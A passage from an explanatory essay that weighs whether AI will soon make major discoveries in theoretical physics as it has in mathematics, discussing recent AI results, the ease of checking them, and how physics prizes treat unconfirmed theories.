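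A shortage of new data is a serious obstacle to finding the laws beyond the Standard Model, for people as well as for AI. But that shortage can't explain why AI hasn't done more in areas such as scattering amplitudes or the theory of jamming, where the equations are known and progress doesn't depend on new experiments.

AI companies have also put more effort into mathematics, judging by what they publish. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, while the table of physics results lists only six. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for each field, so it is hard to say how much this difference matters. They are still clearly interested in physics. OpenAI employees or visitors worked on three of the six results, and Anthropic produced the nine-loop amplitude.

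It may be too early for AI to have made comparable discoveries in physics. In October 2025 OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, but the model had only found solutions already in print. Eleven months later, an OpenAI system settled a Millennium Prize Problem. Progress in physics has been fast too. Suvrat Raju, who helped lead the test by Chandra and colleagues, told Kagan-Kans that about six months earlier a leading model had failed the first problem he tried. By the time the test was finished, the best model could solve almost everything in it. If time is the main reason physics is behind mathematics, the gap should shrink noticeably over the next year or two, though better problem-solving will help less if physics lacks precise questions.

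### Should physics be classed with mathematics?

The case for expecting AI to transform theoretical physics soon after mathematics depends on three premises:

1. Physicists can check results in theoretical physics at a desk.
2. AI makes its first major discoveries in fields where results are cheap to check.
3. The major discoveries in theoretical physics are among the results that physicists can check at a desk.

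Premise 1 is true of many results, but the checks vary greatly in quality and in the effort they take. A computer can test an amplitude in seconds, whereas an argument like Craig's takes experts weeks to check. AI may reduce that effort. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin told Kagan-Kans that he now runs one of his old papers a day through GPT-6 Astra to look for errors, and that it comments on nearly all of them. (OpenAI gives Karch a free subscription.) But none of these checks can show that a theory describes nature.

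The record in mathematics is good evidence for premise 2, but it comes mostly from one field in a single year. Easy checking also doesn't fully explain that record, since AI has done little in category theory, where proofs are also easy to check. In physics, agents can now do nearly any well-defined calculation that specialists give them, but this hasn't produced a notable breakthrough. Easy checking seems to help AI more with answering questions than with finding ones worth answering.

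Premise 3 is the most doubtful. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) divides discoveries in physics into three rough categories. The least fundamental is a new solution or capability, such as a better way to predict the weather. The second is a new law or formula, like Kepler's. The most fundamental is a new mathematical framework or principle, like those behind general relativity and quantum mechanics. The paper gives examples of AI discoveries in the first two categories, including the recent formulas for amplitudes, but has only a question mark in the third.

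Shalyt and colleagues also argue that AI has been moving in the wrong direction. Human physics went from predicting patterns, as Mayan astronomers did, to finding laws and then principles. Early AI programs such as BACON looked for explicit laws, while many of the best-known recent systems, such as GraphCast for weather, predict very accurately without giving any law. They think that if this continues, AI may never propose a serious theory of quantum gravity.

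The trend is real, but the authors may be too pessimistic about where it leads. All six results in the table are explicit formulas or proofs, and most came from language models, which are much better suited to this kind of work than a weather model. The categories also overlap, as they acknowledge. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 result was technically only a new solution of Einstein's equations, but it led physicists to black holes. An AI system that is good at solving equations might change physics in the same way without inventing a new principle.

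Few people think theoretical physics belongs entirely with mathematics or entirely apart from it. Alexandru Lupsasca comes closest to grouping them together. He regards the gluon formula as a significant discovery, and physicists confirmed it without an experiment. Shalyt and colleagues are nearer the opposite view, as is Tom Zahavy, who doubts that language models can make the conceptual leap Einstein made. Many working physicists are somewhere in between. Juan Maldacena told Kagan-Kans that he uses AI to search the literature and do calculations, including some that would once have been too long. Raju thinks AI has nearly reached the ceiling for well-defined calculations, but he and his coauthors still think human experts are needed to set the direction.

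### Does a simplified theory count as physics?

How many discoveries physics can claim depends on whether these results count as physics or mathematics. The nine-loop amplitude belongs to a theory that doesn't describe our world, the gluon formula requires a spacetime with two dimensions of time, and the Veneziano amplitude works best in 26 dimensions. Even the jamming proof is about spheres in infinitely many dimensions. Live Science treated that proof as mathematics, referring to a "math puzzle" in its headline (Skuse, 2026, *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI*).

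We can reasonably count a proof about a simplified theory as physics if the theory helps us understand a real system. The jamming theory does, because its exponents are close to those of three-dimensional packings, which people can simulate or build. The nine-loop amplitude helps much less directly, by helping physicists develop methods that they may later use for real gluons. By this test, the same kind of proof can be physics in one case and mostly mathematics in another.

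Parisi's own career shows that the line is hard to draw. Around 1980 he used methods that mathematicians couldn't justify to find a formula for a simplified model of a spin glass (a disordered magnetic material) in which every atom interacts with every other. Michel Talagrand published a proof of the formula in 2006. Parisi shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, largely for this work and what grew out of it, long after other scientists had used his ideas to understand real disordered materials. Talagrand won the 2024 Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

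The Nobel committee has generally wanted evidence from nature before honouring a theory. Peter Higgs and François Englert waited 49 years for their prize, until experimenters found the Higgs boson. Einstein won for his law of the photoelectric effect, which experiments had confirmed, not for relativity. Roger Penrose received half of the 2020 prize for a mathematical result, his 1965 proof that general relativity leads to black holes. But the other half went to two astronomers who had found strong evidence of a black hole at the centre of our galaxy.

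Some prizes don't require experimental confirmation. In 2019 the inventors of supergravity, a theory that combines gravity with supersymmetry, won a special Breakthrough Prize worth $3 million, although no experiment has found evidence for the theory. An AI-generated theory of the same kind could qualify as a major discovery by that standard as soon as physicists found it convincing and useful, but it might have to wait decades for the measurement that the Nobel committee usually requires.
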